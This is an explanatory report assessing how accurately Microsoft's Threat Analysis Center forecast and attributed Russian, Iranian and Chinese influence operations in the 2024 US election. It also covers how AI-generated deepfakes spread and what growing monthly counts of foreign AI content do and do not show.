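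Public reports from companies and researchers mattered more in 2026 because the federal government was doing less to counter foreign influence. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) reports that the administration cut staff who detected foreign disinformation and dismantled centers that tracked it. In October, *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that states and industry were getting less federal help before the midterms. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) drew on threat reports from technology firms and independent monitors for "a glimpse" of how foreign governments were changing their tactics.

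The cuts probably leave MTAC with fewer federal officials who can compare its findings with classified intelligence and pass them to the states. Local election offices that relied on federal warnings may now need Microsoft to warn them directly. A company is a weaker substitute in one respect, because it has customers and commercial interests to protect and can decide for itself what to disclose.

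The government was still doing some work on foreign influence. *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the intelligence agencies gave Congress a classified assessment of the subject in October. The two senior Democrats who described the assessment, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, also reported better access under the intelligence chief Jay Clayton, according to *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026). But a classified assessment does little for a county election office, which needs information it can use and share.

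The center can also share its findings with other governments. According to NPR, the Russian operations active in the midterms had targeted elections in France and Germany earlier in 2026, and France's VIGINUM had already used Microsoft's research in its investigation of Storm-1516.

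## What the center reported about elections and AI, and how well it held up

The center published five reports on the 2024 US presidential election, from November 2023 to October 2024. In the last months of the campaign, US prosecutors and intelligence agencies described many of the same operations, so readers can compare the two accounts. The center was mostly right about which governments were behind the operations it described, but less reliable in predicting what those governments would do next.

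### The first forecast

Microsoft's *Protecting Election 2024 from foreign malign influence* (November 8, 2023) began with the 2022 midterms, which had passed without an effective operation by Russia, Iran or China. The center gave some of the credit to US institutions and technology companies. It also pointed out that congressional races are hard to influence from abroad because each of the hundreds of districts has its own voters and candidates. A presidential election is a single contest that affects US policy on Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The center therefore expected Russia, Iran and China to try to influence the 2024 race, and it considered Russia the "most committed and capable threat".

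The report had little evidence at that point. Its main example was a network of accounts that had been part of a 2020 operation linked to the Internet Research Agency. Within two weeks of the first primary debate in August 2023, the network had turned to the coming election. The center had seen no cyberattack that it could tie to the election and no significant activity by Iran. Most of the report consisted of forecasts, which used words such as "likely" rather than numerical probabilities.

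In its most specific forecast, the center expected the balance to shift from election influence to election interference as Election Day approached. US intelligence defines influence as any foreign effort to affect an election, including voters' opinions, and interference as the part of that effort aimed at technical aspects, such as voter registration.

The public evidence is against this forecast. Two weeks before the vote, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, reported in its *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) that it had no information that any foreign actor intended to compromise the running of the election. The agencies' later warnings were about influence operations using fake videos and articles.

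### Russia's slow start

In April 2024, Microsoft reported that Russian activity had begun more slowly than in 2016 or 2020 but had picked up in the previous 45 days. The center said it was tracking at least 70 Russian actors. It gave examples from a few of them, including two Doppelganger sites called "Election Watch" and "50 States of Lie", but it did not list them all, and Microsoft remains the only source for the number.

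The center also wrote that the most prolific Russian actors had links to the Russian Presidential Administration, and that Russia was relying less on its intelligence services. The evidence for this is strong for Doppelganger. On September 4, the Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 of the network's web domains, citing an FBI affidavit that drew on the operators' meeting notes and project proposals. According to the affidavit, three Russian companies ran the network under the direction of the Presidential Administration, particularly Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior official there. The claim looks weaker for Storm-1516, which the center ranked as the most impactful Russian actor of the first half of 2024, because Western officials now believe the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, backs it.

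In April, the center also warned that Star Blizzard, the hacking group formerly called SEABORGIUM, was targeting Western think tanks. It wrote that this "may be the first in a series" of Russian hacks meant to affect the election. The Record's *Russian disinformation efforts around US elections ‘kicked into gear’* (2024) omitted the "may" and reported that Microsoft officials believed this was the first in a series. Iran later carried out a hack-and-leak operation against a US campaign, but none of the center's three later election reports described a Russian one.

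### Iran and the Trump campaign

The center's most consequential finding appeared in Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (August 9, 2024). In June, a group run by an intelligence unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which Microsoft calls Mint Sandstorm, had taken over a former senior adviser's email account and used it to write to a high-ranking official of a presidential campaign. The message looked like a forwarded email, and its link passed through a domain that the hackers controlled. Microsoft did not name the campaign or say whether the attack had worked.

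Microsoft stated the phishing as fact but was more careful about two related cases. Mint Sandstorm had also tried and failed to log in to a former presidential candidate's account, but Microsoft wrote that it needed more evidence to connect this to the election. Another IRGC-linked group had broken into an account at a county government in a swing state, a case Microsoft described as difficult to judge. This caution was sensible, since Iranian groups often spy on US officials for other reasons.

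Donald Trump's campaign then blamed Iran for a breach of its systems. Trump and his advisers based this on Microsoft's report, according to Defense One (2024), so the public case at first depended on one company. Iran's mission to the United Nations denied any involvement, according to The National's *Iran hackers and cyber groups step up efforts to influence US election* (2024). On August 19, ODNI, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA jointly attributed the compromise of Trump's campaign to Iran (ODNI, 2024).

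The most detailed confirmation is in the Justice Department's *Three IRGC Cyber Actors Indicted for ‘Hack-and-Leak’ Operation*, a press release of September 27. Prosecutors alleged that in about May, three IRGC employees began targeting people connected with the campaign and stole documents and emails. Between June 27 and July 3, the hackers sent stolen material to three people they associated with the opposing campaign, none of whom replied. From late July through August, they offered journalists material about possible vice-presidential candidates.

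These dates show that the center's August report lagged behind the hackers' activity. It said the IRGC's hackers were in a "preparatory stage" for influence operations, but according to prosecutors they had already been sending out stolen documents for six weeks. The timing also counts against the November 2023 forecast, which predicted that any Iranian operation would come much closer to Election Day.

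The indictment is not wholly independent of Microsoft, because prosecutors thanked the company, along with Google, Yahoo and Meta, for its help. No court has tested its allegations. The press release does not name Mint Sandstorm, so the link to that group is inferred from the matching target, dates and IRGC connection. Even so, the FBI ran its own long investigation, and the case against Iran no longer depends on Microsoft's claims.

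The August report also exposed four Iranian websites that posed as US news outlets. One of them, Nio Thinker, targeted liberal readers and insulted Trump, while Savannah Time claimed to be a conservative local paper. Page code and clues in the articles suggested that the operators used AI tools to reword stories stolen from real publications. The center had seen no significant sharing of the sites on social media. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) also reported that Iranian actors were using AI to write articles for fake news sites, though it did not name the sites.

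### Russian videos against Harris and Walz

After Joe Biden left the race in July, Russian actors at first struggled to change targets. By September 17, Microsoft had found two staged Storm-1516 videos aimed at Kamala Harris's campaign. One, which received millions of views, showed supposed Harris supporters attacking someone described as a Trump rallygoer. The other was the hit-and-run hoax. A second Russian actor, Storm-1679, had spent months on the Paris Olympics before it also turned to Harris. Its video of a fake New York billboard had more than 100,000 views on X within four hours.

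ODNI's mid-September update confirmed that Russian actors had staged the hit-and-run video. An intelligence official discussing the video told reporters that the agencies agreed with a Microsoft assessment, according to The Hill's *US adversaries using AI to enhance disinformation effort ahead of election*. The agencies did not publish their evidence, so it is unclear how much of it came from Microsoft. They also blamed Russia generally, without naming Storm-1516.

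In the same report, the center made the larger claim that it had seen all Russian influence actors turn on the Democratic candidate in the last 90 days of three presidential elections in a row, and it concluded that the order came from the top of the Kremlin. The published evidence for that conclusion is thin. Actors who already opposed Biden had to find a new target once Harris replaced him, and they could all have learned of the change from the news. The Doppelganger records are evidence that the Kremlin directed one network, but they don't show that anyone coordinated all the actors.

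On October 16, a video appeared on X in which a supposed former student falsely accused Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, of sexual assault. It got nearly 5 million views in less than a day. Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024), published a week later, attributed the video to Storm-1516 with "moderate confidence"; the center rarely stated how certain it was. By then ODNI, citing new intelligence and signs of manipulation in the files, had already blamed Russian actors for fabricating claims of illegal conduct by Walz earlier in his career, but the government again did not confirm which group was responsible.

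Watts was less careful in the blog post that accompanied the report, and made stronger claims than the analysts had. In Microsoft's *As the U.S. election nears, Russia, Iran and China step up influence* (2024), he put the Walz video at "more than 5 million views" and left out the confidence level. He also listed a Storm-1516 video among Russia's "AI-enhanced deepfake videos", though the report describes it as a staged interview in which a man posing as a park ranger accused Harris of killing a rhinoceros in Zambia.

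The October report also covered Taizi Flood, an actor that Microsoft links to China's Ministry of Public Security. Taizi Flood had attacked several Republican members of Congress who criticized Beijing. It accused Senator Marco Rubio of corruption and posted antisemitic messages about Representative Barry Moore. Its campaign against Senator Marsha Blackburn received almost no response from real users.

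This fits ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024), which found that China was trying to influence congressional races but not the presidential one. ODNI also found that China chose its targets regardless of party, mainly because of their stance on Taiwan. The center's examples were all Republicans, so a reader who saw only those could think China was working against one party.

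### The last two weeks

In the October report, the center expected Russia, Iran and China to cast doubt on the integrity of the result, and Russia did so within days. On October 25, ODNI (2024), the FBI and CISA blamed Russian actors for a fake video of someone tearing up ballots in Pennsylvania. On November 1, ODNI (2024), the FBI and CISA blamed Russia for a video of supposed Haitians voting illegally in Georgia. Three days later, they also blamed Russia for a fake interview about election fraud in Arizona. The forecast was correct about Russia, but it was easy to make, since the center had seen foreign governments promote claims of fraud in 2020.

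The center made a riskier forecast about Iran. It expected more operations from Cotton Sandstorm, perhaps "imminently", because the group usually ran new ones every three to ten weeks and Microsoft had last seen one in late July. The group had also probed election-related websites in some swing states in April and studied major US media outlets in May. In 2020, two weeks before the election, it had sent threatening emails to Florida voters while posing as the Proud Boys, a far-right group.

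No such operation had become public by the eve of the vote. On November 4, ODNI (2024), the FBI and CISA warned that Iranian actors "may also seek to create fake media content" to suppress voting or stoke violence, but did not report that any had done so. The center had reasonable grounds for its warning, and it had said that it had not yet seen Cotton Sandstorm target this election with an influence operation.

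In September the center also described Russian hacktivist groups as "another, perhaps more pressing threat" than Russia's propaganda actors. The agencies did not mention hacktivists in their three joint statements in the last two weeks. The Russian threat they described was fabricated videos and articles, a tactic the center already knew well from Storm-1516.

### Deepfakes and crowds

The center logged cases of government actors using generative AI and sorted them by type of manipulation. Democracy Forward and two of Microsoft's AI teams helped analyze them. For each election report, the analysts considered how far such content had spread and whether it seemed to have deceived anyone.

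By April 2024 they had concluded that it rarely did either. Fully synthetic videos of Vladimir Putin or Volodymyr Zelensky were common, but social media users quickly debunked them. Simple forgeries did better. A fake news story with a real outlet's logo typically got several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video the center had assessed.

Watts explained why at a cybersecurity conference in September 2024. Audiences had been "remarkably brilliant about detecting deepfakes in crowds", he said, according to The Washington Times (2024). People who have watched a politician many times notice when a fake isn't quite right, and on a public platform they can tell everyone else. "It's when they're alone that they tend to get duped," he said. Someone who receives a fake phone call or direct message has no one else there to help spot it.

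The center found other conditions that help a fake succeed:

- A little AI-generated material inside a real video is more convincing than a video that is entirely fake.
- Fake audio works better than fake video, because it has fewer clues to give it away. The center's example was a recording in Slovakia that supposedly captured the politician Michal Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová.
- People are easier to fool about someone they don't know well, such as a local election worker.
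- People are also easier to fool when they are frightened or when news is breaking.

Watts's explanation is plausible, but the log can't establish it. Analysts can only record a fake that somebody has recognized, so a deepfake that fooled everyone would be missing from the log. They also see few private calls and messages, where Watts thought people were most vulnerable. Microsoft has not published the log or explained how it judged that an audience was deceived.

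A crowd can also recognize a fake without stopping its spread. The Walz video reached millions of people even though fact-checkers identified it as manipulated while it was circulating.

In October the center compared two videos to argue that older techniques had "much more impact and reach" than AI. A deepfake in which Harris appeared to say that Trump refused to "even die with dignity" received tens of thousands of views, while the staged hit-and-run video received millions of impressions. But Storm-1516 had a network of websites and influencers to promote its video, and the deepfake began on Russian-language accounts, so the gap may be due more to distribution than to AI. The Walz video doesn't help decide between these explanations, because researchers were unsure how it was manipulated.

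US intelligence reached a similar overall view. ODNI reported in September 2024 that generative AI was improving and speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionized them. However, ODNI found that Russia had produced the most AI content about the US election, whereas the center had said in April that China's growing use of AI in election campaigns set it apart from Russia. The findings may differ because Russia increased its output over the summer, or because ODNI and the center counted different material, since much of China's AI content was not about the election's outcome.

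### The monthly counts

The center's 2024 findings applied to that year's tools and habits, and it soon reported a change. Microsoft's 2025 Digital Defense Report described "AI-first actors", which rely mainly on AI-generated content and try to exhaust audiences and detection systems with its volume. The report also described fake copies of trusted news anchors and attempts to plant propaganda in AI training data.

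A chart on page 49 of that report shows how many samples of AI content the center attributed to foreign governments each month. AP's *Microsoft: Russia, China increasingly using AI to escalate cyberattacks on the US* put the July 2025 total at more than 200. As of September 2024, Watts's "hundreds" of cases had taken 14 months to collect.

News reports give different rates of growth. AP wrote that the July 2025 total was more than double that of July 2024. Zhou (2025), in *Microsoft: Sharp Increase in AI-Aided Cyberattacks From Russia, China*, wrote that it was more than four times the July 2024 total and more than ten times the July 2023 total. The chart prints no monthly totals to confirm either multiple. If the July 2025 total was just over 200, the July 2024 total was at most about 50 by Zhou's figure and about 100 by AP's. Both reports can be true, and both support the conclusion that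 the total at least doubled in a year.

A higher count does not mean a greater effect, because a video that nobody watched adds as much to the total as one with 5 million views. The count also depends on how many analysts are looking, which actors they follow and how well they recognize AI content. As AI becomes an ordinary tool for editing and translation, more propaganda will be made partly with AI even if the amount of propaganda stays the same.

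Later figures have the same limits. The center counted an average of over 330 AI-generated videos a month from Storm-1516, a Russian actor, in the first quarter of 2026. If it counted the same way in both periods, that one actor was producing more than the center had found from all foreign governments in July 2025.

Microsoft scores AI content for impact using the same three tests it applies to actors. A second chart in the 2025 report plots average impact against average sophistication, both on a scale from 0 to 10, for China, Iran and Russia. These averages are a poor guide because, by the center's own estimate, a few actors cause nearly all the impact. One widely seen fake could have more effect than hundreds of failed ones and still barely change a country's average.
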